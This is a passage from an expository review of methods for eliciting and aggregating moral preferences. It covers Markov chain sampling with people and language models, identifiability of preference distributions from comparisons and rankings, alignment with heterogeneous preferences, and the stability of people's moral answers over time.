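Leaving out the eight people was reasonable here because everyone had learned a distribution with one peak, so chains that never met had clearly not converged. In a moral study, separate chains might instead mean that a person approves of two very different kinds of policy. Excluding that person would remove a real feature of their views from the data.

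### Sliders instead of pairs

A choice between two items provides at most one bit of information. In Gibbs Sampling with People, the method that Harrison and colleagues introduced, a participant instead moves a slider that changes one feature of an item while the others stay fixed. The next step uses a slider for another feature, and so on in rotation. Under the same random utility model, the chance of choosing position i is

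P(i) = exp(γu(i)) / Σ exp(γu(j))

where the sum runs over all positions j on the slider. This is exactly the conditional distribution that a Gibbs sampler would draw from if its target were proportional to exp(γu). There are no proposals to tune. The formula does assume that the participant considers the whole slider and that the noise at neighbouring positions is independent, which is doubtful when the positions look almost the same.

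Harrison and colleagues compared the methods by looking for the colours that people associate with eight words, such as "lavender" and "chocolate". The three sliders controlled hue, saturation and lightness. For every word, each method ran five chains of 30 steps:

| Method | Participants | Answers per step |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two colours | 57 | 1 |
| Slider | 53 | 1 |
| Slider with aggregation | 312 | 10, averaged |

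The three groups totalled 422 people. Another 322 people rated how well the resulting colours matched the words, on a scale from 1 to 4. The slider chains reached high ratings faster than the chains of paired choices and ended with better colours, even after adjusting for the extra time a slider takes. Aggregation raised the ratings further.

High ratings show that the samples are good examples, but not that they have the right spread. A method that always returned the single best lavender would score well. Harrison and colleagues ran an extra analysis to allow for this trade-off between quality and variety, and the slider method kept its advantage over paired choices. Aggregation deliberately favours the best examples over variety. Averaging ten independent, normally distributed answers divides their variance by ten, which has the same effect as multiplying γ by ten.

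Averaging also goes wrong if people disagree. Suppose ten people use a slider to set the share of a budget that should go to children, and five choose 10% while five choose 90%. The next participant would start from 50%, which nobody chose. Harrison and colleagues also tried passing on the range where answers were most common instead of the mean. In this example, that would avoid the 50% but pass on only one camp's view.

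### What a shared chain samples

In the colour study, each step of a chain came from a different person. Harrison and colleagues treat differences between participants' utilities as part of the random noise, which they argue is independent from step to step because each participant answers only once per chain. Using a different person at each step makes the chain mathematically well behaved, but it changes what the chain measures.

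As an illustration, suppose a population consists of two equal camps with opposite views on three policies. The first two rows show how often a chain would visit each policy if one member of the camp answered every question:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of camp A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Member of camp B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Average of the two camps | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.455 |
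| Chain with a random person at each step | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.335 |

Policy 2 has an average density of only 9%, but the shared chain visits it almost as often as the others. In a choice between policies 1 and 2, a member of camp A picks policy 2 with probability 0.09/0.99, or 9%, and a member of camp B picks it with probability 0.09/0.10, or 90%. If the computer selects a person at random, the chance of picking policy 2 is 49.5%. The chances for the other two pairs are also close to 50%, so the chain spends about a third of its time at each policy.

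When a member of camp A answers alone, the chain leaves policy 1 on only about 5% of steps. In the shared chain, a member of camp B is just as likely to answer next and accepts either alternative at least 90% of the time, so the chain leaves policy 1 on about half of all steps. If it reaches policy 3, members of camp A accept a move to policy 2 with 90% probability, since they like policy 3 even less. The chain spends more time at policy 2 because each camp keeps moving it away from the other's favourite.

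The random utility model was designed to describe a person who occasionally makes an unusual choice, then returns to their usual one. Applied to a shared chain, it treats the whole population as one such person, with almost no preference among the three policies. In reality, people have lasting disagreements, but a shared chain can't show this because each person is asked only once.

When the camps are unequal in size, the shared chain can even rank the policies in the wrong order. If 70% of people belong to camp A, the average densities for policies 1, 2 and 3 are 0.63, 0.09 and 0.28, but the shared chain settles at 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. This puts policy 2 ahead of policy 3, which 30% of the population strongly favours.

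The result is misleading as a description of what people think, though policy 2 could be defended as a compromise. With equal camps, the shared chain's figures are close to those from averaging the two camps' utilities, which would give 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. That might be a sensible way to choose a policy, but nobody has deliberately chosen to combine views this way.

Harrison and colleagues did compare the two designs in their study of emotional speech, where participants adjusted recordings to sound angry, happy or sad. Chains completed by one person and chains shared between people gave much the same results. The participants, all in the United States, probably agreed on how these emotions sound, so this reassuring result is little evidence about subjects on which people are divided.

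### One chain per person

The simplest remedy is to give each person their own chain and average the results. In the policy example, this recovers the correct shares of 0.455, 0.09 and 0.455. Unlike the average, the separate chains also show that the population contains two camps rather than one group torn between policies 1 and 3. However, the exponent γ is still unknown. If everyone chose with a γ of 2, policy 2's share would appear to be 1%, and with a γ of one half it would appear to be 22%.

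Separate chains also require many choices from each participant. In *Uncovering Category Representations with Linked MCMC with people*, León-Villagrá, Otsubo and colleagues (2020) asked eight people to choose between drawings of fruit that varied in six features. Each person made about 6,000 choices in around three hours, split across nine chains covering apples, oranges and grapes. A chain of 667 choices gave only about as much information as 11 independent draws. At that rate, reaching the 400 effective draws that Vehtari and colleagues recommend would take about 25,000 choices.

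### Linked chains

To reduce the burden, León-Villagrá and colleagues also tested linked chains, in which each person answers for a while and the next person continues from where they stopped. The 123 participants each spent about 15 minutes on the task. The distributions were very similar to those from the separate chains, and 40 other people rated the fruit from both as about equally convincing.

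Grapes were a partial exception. The separate chains produced several peaks, including one at oblong grapes, while the linked chains produced a single peak at round ones. Perhaps some people pictured oblong grapes and linking hid the difference, but the first group had only eight people, so this could be chance. León-Villagrá and colleagues warn that linking would hide individual differences wherever people vary a lot.

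How much it blurs depends on how long each person's turn lasts. In the example with two equal camps, the share of policy 2 changes as follows:

| Answers in a row from each person | Share of policy 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 9.4% |
| Separate chains | 9% |

Ten answers remove most of the error because a chain with only three policies settles within a few steps. The fruit chains moved much more slowly, needing about 60 choices to produce one independent draw. Each linked participant made about 390 choices across nine chains, or roughly 44 per chain, so a chain usually passed to the next participant before it could reflect the views of the person answering.

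León-Villagrá and colleagues propose linking people who are likely to think alike, such as children with similar vocabularies. A moral study could link people by religion or politics, but the researcher would have to guess in advance which divisions matter, and the results would still obscure disagreement within each group.

### Gatekeepers

Another way to make individual chains practical is to waste fewer questions. In *PriorProbe*, Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026) study how individuals read facial expressions, giving each participant their own chain. They use a neural network as a "gatekeeper" that proposes only plausible faces. Participants sometimes choose which of two faces better shows an emotion, and sometimes which of two emotions better describes a face. They report that each participant's results helped a neural network predict how that participant would classify ambiguous faces.

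If a gatekeeper proposes item x with probability G(x), regardless of the current item, the chain visits items in proportion to p(x) × G(x) rather than p(x). The researcher then has to weight each sample by 1/G(x) to recover p.

Suppose a member of camp B answers, but the gatekeeper reflects camp A's views and proposes the three policies with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The chain's raw shares are 0.345, 0.310 and 0.345, which suggest no preference. Weighting restores the correct 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. But the gatekeeper proposes policy 3 only once in a hundred steps on average, so in a short session this person may never see their favourite. If the gatekeeper gave it a probability of zero, weighting could not recover it. A gatekeeper trained mainly on majority opinion would therefore make individual chains efficient for the majority but unreliable for everyone else.

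### What a moral space would need

Colours are convenient because every slider setting gives a visible colour and a small movement changes the colour only slightly. Moral options are harder to arrange this way.

The options people choose between have to involve trade-offs. If a chain could freely vary the features of the transport policies in Martinho and colleagues' study, nearly everyone would move it towards low taxes, short journeys and no deaths, and the researcher would learn nothing about how people weigh these against each other. A useful space would contain only combinations of features that are possible together, such as different ways to divide a fixed budget.

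The results also depend on what the space contains. Adding a near-copy of one policy roughly doubles that policy's share of the samples, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Harrison and colleagues saw a related effect when participants adjusted computer-generated faces to look "trustworthy" or "intelligent". A large number of the resulting faces were white, which the researchers think may be partly due to biases in the image generator's training data.

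Written scenarios have no natural numerical scales to adjust. In *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2019) solve this by building a network of items. A computer estimates how similar each pair of items is, then links every item to the same number of neighbours, favouring links between similar items. Each proposal is a randomly chosen neighbour of the current item, and because every item has the same number of neighbours, the proposals are symmetric. A poor measure of similarity slows the chain down but doesn't change its long-run distribution, provided that the chain can reach every item.

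A list of yes-or-no features might also work. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) ran Gibbs Sampling with People on four-by-four grids of red and white squares. There are 65,536 possible grids, too many to rate one by one. Each participant saw a grid with one square covered and chose its colour so that the whole grid would follow a very simple rule. Another participant then saw the resulting grid with a different square covered.

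In a moral version, the 16 squares could be 16 rules for allocating donated organs, such as "give priority to children". A participant would see which of 15 rules were in force and decide whether to include the remaining one. This would reveal which rules people favor in combination, such as a rule they accept only alongside another. Kumar and colleagues passed each grid from person to person, so a moral version would need separate chains to avoid mixing the preferences of opposed groups.

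### An application to moral words

Hsu and colleagues applied their network method to morality, with a separate set of chains for each person. They used 160 words associated with five "moral foundations", which are broad areas of moral concern from a theory in social psychology. Each foundation had 32 words. The 251 American participants answered 400 questions each about which of two words was more relevant to morality. The analysis compared the 131 who called themselves liberal with the 52 who called themselves conservative:

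| Foundation | Share of choices, liberals | Share of choices, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and care | 27% | 15% |
| Fairness | 29% | 19% |
| Loyalty to the group | 10% | 10% |
| Authority | 13% | 15% |
| Purity | 21% | 41% |

The theory predicts that liberals care mainly about harm and fairness while conservatives care about all five foundations. Hsu and colleagues consider their results consistent with this prediction, but purity far outweighed the other foundations among conservatives, which the earlier research had not found.

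The exponent could account for part of this. It keeps individual words in the same order but can change the order of totals. Suppose one foundation has a single word with a density of 4, another has six words with a density of 1 each, and all their other words have densities near zero. With a γ of 1, the second foundation leads by 6 to 4. With a γ of 2, the first leads by 16 to 6. Two groups with identical views could therefore seem to favour different foundations if one group chose more decisively.

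Separate chains also show how much people vary within a group. Among conservatives, the share of purity words had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, so some hardly chose them and others chose them most of the time, though part of this spread is sampling noise. Participants were asked which words are relevant to morality, so their answers describe their concept of morality more than their preferences between actions.

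### Chains run on language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and researchers have used them in place of human participants. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) repeated the colour task with OpenAI's GPT-4 for six of the eight words. They gave it colours as numerical codes and compared its samples with Harrison and colleagues' human data. For four of the six words, chains of paired choices came closer to the human distribution than three other methods did.

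The match for this method was still poor, with distances from 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Some of that distance may come from the comparison, which spread each chain's 500 samples over 1,800 cells of colour space.

*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) used pictures instead of colour codes. The researchers tested four models that can interpret images, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B. Models that had to set a slider tended to swing back and forth or take tiny steps, so the researchers showed each model two generated images that differed on one slider and used its choice as a Barker step. They ran ten chains of 2,000 steps for every model and target word.

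Some target words, including "trustworthy" and "criminal", involve moral judgment. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference, all four models placed a slider labelled "East Asian" below 0.5 for "trustworthy". Three placed one labelled "masculine/receding hairline" above 0.5 for "criminal". When the models rated images directly, the results were flatter. Cherep and colleagues caution that their chains show only the direction of an association, not where it came from or whether it affects the models' decisions.

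The exponent complicates comparisons between models too. For "criminal", Gemini's figure on the "masculine/receding hairline" slider was 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the four models together. Gemini may associate the two more strongly, or it may choose more consistently between images. Either way, a chain run on one model samples that model's associations, and the spread of its samples doesn't measure how much people disagree.

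## How much can the answers reveal about the population?

Statistical software returns an estimate for almost any set of survey answers, even when very different populations would have given the same answers. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. A researcher can prove that a quantity isn't identifiable by finding two populations that differ in it but would produce the same distribution of answers.

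In the rescue-boat poll, a population with two types of people and a population with only one would both split 53 to 47. Asking a million more people would measure the 53% more precisely but wouldn't show which population is real, and neither would better recruitment. The mix of types is identifiable only with a different kind of data or an extra assumption about people.

Bayesian methods don't avoid the problem. If two populations predict the data equally well, their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. A researcher who starts out thinking one is four times as likely as the other will still think so after a million answers. The Markov chains can still converge, in which case the problem won't show up in R-hat.

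### One comparison per person

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, ask how few answers per person a researcher needs. As in the rescue-boat example, each person has a list of weights, here one for each of d features. Ge and colleagues scale every list to length 1, because doubling all of someone's weights would not change their choices if people choose without noise. Each list then represents a direction, or a point on a sphere.

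A comparison between options A and B has a direction too, given by A's features minus B's. A person chooses A if their own direction is within 90° of the comparison's. Ge and colleagues assume that researchers can construct a comparison in any direction and draw respondents at random from the population.

Under these assumptions, one comparison per person identifies the population's average preference. Suppose the researcher picks the direction q of each comparison at random. A given person would choose A for every direction within 90° of their own, so the average of those directions points the same way as the person's preference. Nobody answers enough questions to reveal their own direction. But the researcher can average over people and over comparisons in either order, so one answer each is enough:

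average preference = (1/c) × average of (answer × q)

The answer is 1 for A and 0 for B. The number c is known, and equals 1/π with two features and roughly 0.4/√d when the number of features, d, is large. An option's average utility depends only on the average preference, so we can use the same data to find the option with the highest average utility.

The answers don't show how much people disagree. Suppose views about car accidents depend on two features, whether a group is younger and whether it is crossing legally. Each person is a point on a circle. In an evenly spread population, every direction is equally common. In a polarised population, half the people favour the young and the law-abiding, with equal weight on each, and the other half favour the old and the jaywalkers. These two camps are at opposite ends of a diagonal.

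Every comparison divides the circle in half, and people in one half choose A, so half of the evenly spread population always chooses A. In the polarised population, the dividing line puts one camp on each side, unless it runs through both camps, in which case everyone is indifferent. Apart from these ties, every comparison splits both populations 50–50. Ge and colleagues use a polarised population of this kind to prove that one comparison per person cannot identify the second moment, which measures how widely people differ and on which features.

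The difference between these populations could matter a great deal to a policymaker. In the polarised population, a policy that favours the young and the law-abiding could give half the people a utility of 1 and the other half −1. A policy that favours young jaywalkers over law-abiding old people would leave everyone in that population indifferent. In the evenly spread population, the two policies are equally divisive. Both policies have an average utility of zero in both populations.

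### Two comparisons per person

Now suppose each person answers two questions, one about age and one about the crossing signal:

| Groups the person would save | Evenly spread | Polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Young, law-abiding | 25% | 50% |
| Young, jaywalking | 25% | 0% |
| Old, law-abiding | 25% | 0% |
| Old, jaywalking | 25% | 50% |

A few dozen people would be enough to tell the populations apart. If the researcher threw away the record of which answers came from the same person, only the 50–50 splits would remain.

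These two questions can't distinguish an even spread from four equal camps, one in the middle of each quarter of the circle, because both populations produce 25% in every row. To tell them apart, the researcher needs comparisons in other directions. For example, if one comparison is about age alone and the other is 30° away, about 42% of the evenly spread population chooses A both times, compared with 50% of the population with four camps. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire population distribution if the directions of both comparisons vary freely from person to person.

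The proof splits the distribution into two parts. The odd part is how much more common each direction is than its opposite, and the even part is how common the two are together. People with opposite preferences always give opposite answers, so adding equal numbers of both moves every result towards 50%, by an amount that doesn't depend on which pair of opposite directions they hold. Single answers therefore determine the odd part completely but give no information about the even part.

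A second answer from each person reveals the even part of the distribution, which single answers miss. Two people with opposite preferences give opposite answers to both questions, so if one person's two answers match, the other's do too. How often answers match therefore depends on the even part, and the match rates for all pairs of directions determine it.

This is consistent with the earlier example, in which two answers about age could not reveal that a population consisted of two opposed camps. In that example, everyone answered the same comparison and people could differ in how strongly they felt, whereas here the comparisons vary and everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude.

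One answer per person can also be enough to tell the two populations apart if it records how strong the preference is. In a graded comparison, people report whether they strongly prefer A, which Ge and colleagues model as a utility difference of at least τ, a threshold between 0 and 1. If τ is 0.8, only people whose preferences lie within about 37° of the comparison's direction say yes. For a comparison about age alone, that is about 20% of the evenly spread population and nobody in the polarised one, whose members are all at least 45° away.

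This works for almost every threshold. One exception is τ = 0.5, where the people who say yes are those within 60° of the comparison on either side, a third of the circle. Three equal camps spaced 120° apart would always have one camp in that third, so their answers would be the same as those of an evenly spread population. Graded answers also require people to mean the same thing by "strongly", and the researcher has to control the size of the difference between the options as well as its direction.

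### Sample sizes and assumptions

Ge and colleagues calculate how many people are enough to estimate each moment with an error of at most ε, except with a small probability δ. Leaving out constant factors, the guarantees are:

| Quantity | Answers per person | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference | 1 | d/ε² × log(1/δ) |
| Second moment | 2 | d/ε² × log(d/δ) |
| k-th moment | k | (2π)^k × k × d^⌈k/2⌉/ε² × log(d/δ) |
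| k-th moment | 2 | k × (d + 1)^(3k+2)/ε² × log(d/δ) |

Measuring the second moment is therefore hardly more demanding than measuring the average, provided that everyone answers two questions. Finer details may require much larger samples. The fourth moment, for example, helps to distinguish two camps from a smooth spread with the same variance. With 18 features, as in Kim and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine, the factor that depends on d in the upper limit on sample size is 324 if each person answers four questions, and about 8 × 10^17 if each answers two. Smaller samples may be enough, but a distribution that is identifiable in theory can still be impractical to estimate. For graded comparisons, Ge and colleagues give no guarantee, because the calculation becomes unstable near the exceptional thresholds.

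The results extend to people who choose according to the Bradley-Terry rule, but their answers are noisy and so contain less information. With two features and utility differences of at most 1, c falls from 0.32 to 0.12, so the averaging formula needs at least seven times as many people for the same precision.

Choosing comparisons freely is also hard. Moral Machine scenarios can include only whole numbers of pedestrians. For a chatbot, someone would have to produce two responses that differ in exactly the right direction. Ge and colleagues leave open how much researchers can learn from a restricted set of comparisons.

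The most consequential assumption may be that everyone's weights have length 1. In the rescue-boat example, numbers-first people have weights of (1, 0) and child-first people have weights of (1, 4). The population average is (1, 1.2), which puts the child ahead of the two adults by 0.2. Scaling to length 1 turns (1, 4) into (0.24, 0.97), so the average becomes (0.77, 0.29) and the adults lead by 0.48. One could defend the scaling as a way to stop people with strong feelings from counting for more, but we can't tell from the choices alone whether that is right.

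### Populations with a few types

Latent-class models don't assume equal lengths, but they do assume a small number of classes. In a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each class has its own utility for every option, and these utilities and the class sizes determine the share of people who choose A over B. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines whether these shares determine the utilities and class sizes if nobody knows which answers came from the same person.

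Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of data points gives a first indication. With n options, two classes have 2n − 1 unknowns, which are n − 1 utility differences for each class and the size of one class. The data consist of one share for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four options give 6 shares for 7 unknowns, which is too few, but five options give 10 shares for 9 unknowns. Zhang and colleagues prove generic identifiability for five or more options, meaning that the shares determine both classes, apart from their numbering, for all populations except a set with zero volume.

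The exceptions are easy to construct. In what we can call the allied case, half the people give options 1 and 2 a utility of 2 each, and the other half give them both −2, so the two options have the same supporters. In the rival case, half the people give option 1 a utility of 2 and option 2 a utility of −2, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone gives the remaining options 0 in both cases. Choices between any two options then split 50–50 in both cases. The same split occurs with any two equal camps that have exactly opposite utilities.

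Rankings contain more information than pairwise comparisons. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) consider people who rank all the options. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a person picks a favourite with probability proportional to exp(utility), then picks the next from the remaining options in the same way, until all are ranked. They prove that a mixture of k classes isn't identifiable with 2k − 1 or fewer options. Two classes therefore require at least four options, and four are enough. Three classes require at least six. In OpenAI's exercise, participants ranked four responses to each prompt, so the rankings for a single prompt could identify two classes but not three.

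The proof uses classes that consider all options except option 1 equally good and differ only in how much they like option 1. Only option 1's position in a ranking then gives information about the class, so with 2k − 1 options, each class is described by 2k − 1 probabilities, one for each position. The lists of probabilities for 2k such classes must be linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero, with weights that are not all zero. Zhao and colleagues find a sum with k positive and k negative weights. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different populations, each with k classes, that produce every ranking with the same probability.

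The result applies to a 2008 study by Gormley and Murphy, which used Irish voters' rankings of five candidates to divide them into four blocs. Determining four blocs uniquely requires rankings of at least eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well.

### How a result can be both impossible and generic

Zhao and colleagues also prove that a mixture over m options, with m at least 6, is generically identifiable if it has at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋ factorial classes. For eight options, the limit is 3! = 6 classes. But their impossibility theorem covers eight options with five or more classes, so both theorems apply to mixtures of five or six classes.

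The two theorems are compatible because the impossibility theorem only shows that some populations are indistinguishable, while the generic theorem allows exceptions with zero volume, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area. The impossibility proof uses special populations in which each class considers all but one of the options exactly equal, which is unlikely among real people.

A real population can still be close to an exception, and then a finite sample may not be enough. Suppose the camp that likes option 1 makes up 51% of the population instead of 50%. Option 2 then beats option 3 in 50.8% of answers in the allied case and 49.2% in the rival case. The two cases now produce different answers, but telling them apart takes about 4,000 answers to that comparison.

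Linking each person's answers makes the task much easier. If each person compares option 3 with both option 1 and option 2, people prefer option 3 to both or to neither 79% of the time in the allied case and 21% of the time in the rival case. A few dozen people would be enough to tell the two cases apart. Zhang and colleagues leave open how many unlinked comparisons a researcher needs in general.

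### Longer rankings

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with four chatbot responses. Each population consists of two equal groups:

| Population | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Y | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

If each person ranks only two or three of the four responses, both populations give the same results. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Having each person rank all four responses would show this, but so would having each person compare A with B and C with D.

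Li and colleagues tested the effect of ranking length in simulations. They gave each artificial response a separate score for each group, trained a small language model, Qwen-3-0.6B, on the resulting rankings, and checked whether it assigned new rankings to the right group. With three or four groups, training on pairs did no better than random guessing, while training on sufficiently long rankings recovered the groups. They explain this by Zhao and colleagues' bound, but they apply the bound to the length of each ranking, whereas the original theorem applies it to the total number of options. Zhang and colleagues showed that even pairs can generically identify two classes if people compare at least five options, so the failure with pairs may partly reflect the difficulty of learning from limited data.

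For real data with short rankings, Li and colleagues use a language model to generate extra responses and add them to the bottom of each ranking. They report that tripling the length of the rankings improved performance by 4.6%. A scoring model rated over 81% of the generated responses below the originals, so the placement is usually plausible. But nobody ranked these responses, so they can't show whether a person who prefers A to B also prefers C to D. Their proof that longer rankings identify the groups applies to rankings in which any response, including a generated one, can come first, so it doesn't cover rankings in which the generated responses always go at the bottom.

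### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Ge and colleagues note that alignment datasets typically don't record who gave which answer. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that if people belong to different types, and each type can have any utilities, such anonymous comparisons don't determine how the options rank by average utility. This holds for any continuous choice model, such as the Bradley-Terry rule, even with only two types and two options.

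The rescue-boat poll can't show which outcome is better on average, because it can't distinguish the two-type population from the one-type population. The child has the higher average utility in the first, but in the second the adults average 2 and the child just under 1.9. Ge and colleagues can identify the average only because they assume utilities of a particular form and scale. Zhang and colleagues' result requires exactly two classes and at least five options, and doesn't cover exceptional populations.

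Shirali and colleagues also consider how much people vary in their preference for one option over another. They show that no M-estimator, a broad family of methods that includes maximum likelihood, can reliably recover this variance from anonymous data, however large the dataset. Pairs of answers from the same person are enough for an approximate estimate:

variance ≈ [P(A both times) − P(A)²] / slope²

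The slope is measured on the Bradley-Terry curve at the average utility difference. In the earlier example, 70% of answers favoured the younger group and 55% of people chose it twice. If the average utility difference corresponds to a 70% chance of choosing the younger group, the slope is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the variance is about 0.06 / 0.21² = 1.4. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, because Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different questions to predict the joint probability.

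They used this estimate to correct direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a simulation with three equal groups, the uncorrected method favoured responses close to the middle group's favourite. The corrected method favoured responses close to the outer groups' favourites, which had a higher average utility.

With even richer data, the average can be recovered exactly, but the method discards every answer on which people disagree. Suppose one numbers-first and one child-first person answer every question. They both choose the two adults 3.5% of the time and both choose the child 25.6% of the time. The ratio of these rates is exp(−2), and −2 is the sum of their utility differences, 1 and −3. Halving that sum gives their average difference, −1. But the two people disagree 71% of the time, so most of their answers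 go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every direct training method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy has to discard disagreements. A developer can avoid discarding them by training a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computing and storage.

### Linked answers, privacy and cost

In practice, researchers should ask each person more than one question and record which answers came from the same person. They can do this without names by giving each participant a random code, like the pseudonymous identifiers in PRISM.

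Linked answers carry a privacy risk, even without names. A fixed list of 13 yes-or-no questions has 8,192 possible answer patterns, so in a small group most people may have a unique pattern. Someone who knows how a colleague answered a few questions might find that colleague's record and read the rest. Details such as age and religion make this easier.

Two answers have only four possible patterns, so a researcher could keep the full records private and publish each session as separate pairs of answers with unrelated codes. The pairs would preserve the information needed to estimate the second moment, but outside researchers would find it much harder to estimate finer details. Ge and colleagues' guarantees for those details are far better when each person answers more questions.

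Asking a second question usually costs little, and it is cheaper than recruiting a second person. However, a second answer from the same person adds less information about the average than an answer from someone new, because one person's answers resemble each other. In the example with 70% and 55%, asking 1,000 people once gives the share favouring the younger group with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Asking 500 people twice gives a standard error of 1.6 points, but the researcher can also estimate how much people differ. This second estimate assumes that only a person's preferences connect their two answers. If people repeat their first answer to appear consistent, the population will look more divided than it is.

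## Do the answers express stable moral preferences?

Asking each person several questions shows how people differ only if each person's preferences stay the same throughout. Suppose someone says on Monday that a kidney should go to the younger of two patients, and on Friday that it should go to the older one. They may have been careless, changed their mind, or read two differently worded questions. If nobody recorded that both answers came from one person, the answers could also be mistaken for a disagreement between two people.

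| Source of variation | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between people | One person always favours the younger patient and another the older | Both give the same answers when asked again |
| Noise within a person | Someone clicks carelessly, or finds the patients almost equally deserving | Answers vary even within one session |
| Change of mind | Someone decides that age shouldn't matter | Answers agree within a session but differ between sessions |
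| Effects of the question | Someone thinks a starving thief did wrong but doesn't deserve blame | Answers depend on whether the question says "wrong" or "blameworthy" |

### The same dilemma, asked again

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. The patients differed in eight features, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six dilemmas came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

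Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the dilemma. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly balanced.

These percentages make people look more consistent than they were. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Even a person who tossed a coin for all six answers over three sessions would depart from their "usual" answer only about 34% of the time on average, because whichever patient they chose more often counts as usual. The participants analyzed may also have been unusually careful, since they were the 404 out of 1,410 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

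Answers were less stable when a participant's estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley-Terry rule predicts this, so the instability doesn't show that anyone's values had changed. Participants who used many features or took longer to answer were also less consistent.

### What noise does to the estimate

Noise makes a population look too divided when people give ratings, but can make it look less divided than it is when they make choices. Suppose someone has a weight of 2 on a feature but clicks at random on 40% of the questions. When the options differ by one unit of the feature, they choose the higher one 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 50% = 73% of the time, about as often as a careful person with a weight of 1 would. In a population with weights of 2 and −2, careless people would therefore look like moderates.

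An obvious remedy is to give each person their own noise term, β(i):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(i) × (u(A) − u(B))))

But, as with the exponent γ in chains driven by people's choices, the researcher can't separate β(i) from the size of the person's weights using the answers alone, and has to fix the scale of the weights in some other way. How often someone clicks at random is easier to estimate, because random clicks also affect easy questions. If the options differ by five units, the careless person chooses the obvious one only 80% of the time, compared with over 99% for the careful person with a weight of 1.

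### Noise or a change of mind?

To look for lasting changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. They compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for agreement by chance. For example, if two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the corrected score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

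The more time there was between two sessions, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was only −0.12. Sixty answers give imprecise estimates of eight weights, so some disagreement would occur even if nobody's preferences had changed. But there is no obvious reason for that imprecision to grow over time, so the decline suggests that preferences did change slightly.

The researchers also split participants at the median on both kinds of stability. In the 153 people who were unstable on both, the importance of individual features appeared to shift strongly over the sessions. This is weaker evidence of real change than it looks, because the measure adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise, and would rise from noisy estimates alone.

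These people's answers were also harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. Noise could explain such gaps, since even a perfect model of someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will be wrong 20% of the time.

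Constant noise less easily explains why predictions got worse with time. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unstable group increased with the number of questions since training. The trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

Repeating questions within and between sessions helps separate noise from change. If 90% of people give the same answer when asked again within a session, and 90% do so a week later, noise is enough to explain the inconsistency. If only 75% give the same answer a week later, something changed during the week, and a third session can show whether the change lasted or was a passing mood. However, people may remember what they said a few minutes earlier, which makes noise look smaller and change look larger.

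A time-indexed model allows for such changes by giving each person a separate list of weights for each session:

w(i, t) = w(i, t − 1) + change(i, t)

The researcher estimates how large the changes typically are. Without a term for these changes, someone whose weight moves from 2 to −2 halfway through a study would get an estimate near zero, a view they may never have held. If many people change in this way, the estimated distribution is too narrow. If most of them move in the same direction, it is also shifted towards their old views.

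Individual changes can also cancel out. If as many people start to favour the young as stop doing so, the population distribution stays the same, but the estimates for the people who changed go out of date. A developer who needs only population shares can therefore sometimes use an estimate for longer than a developer who wants to personalise a system.

### Changes that should count

Some changes in a participant's answers reflect moral learning. For example, a participant might at first give low priority to patients who drank heavily, then come to see addiction as an illness and stop giving these patients low priority. Averaging the old and new answers would produce a compromise that this person rejects. A system meant to reflect their considered view should follow the later answers.

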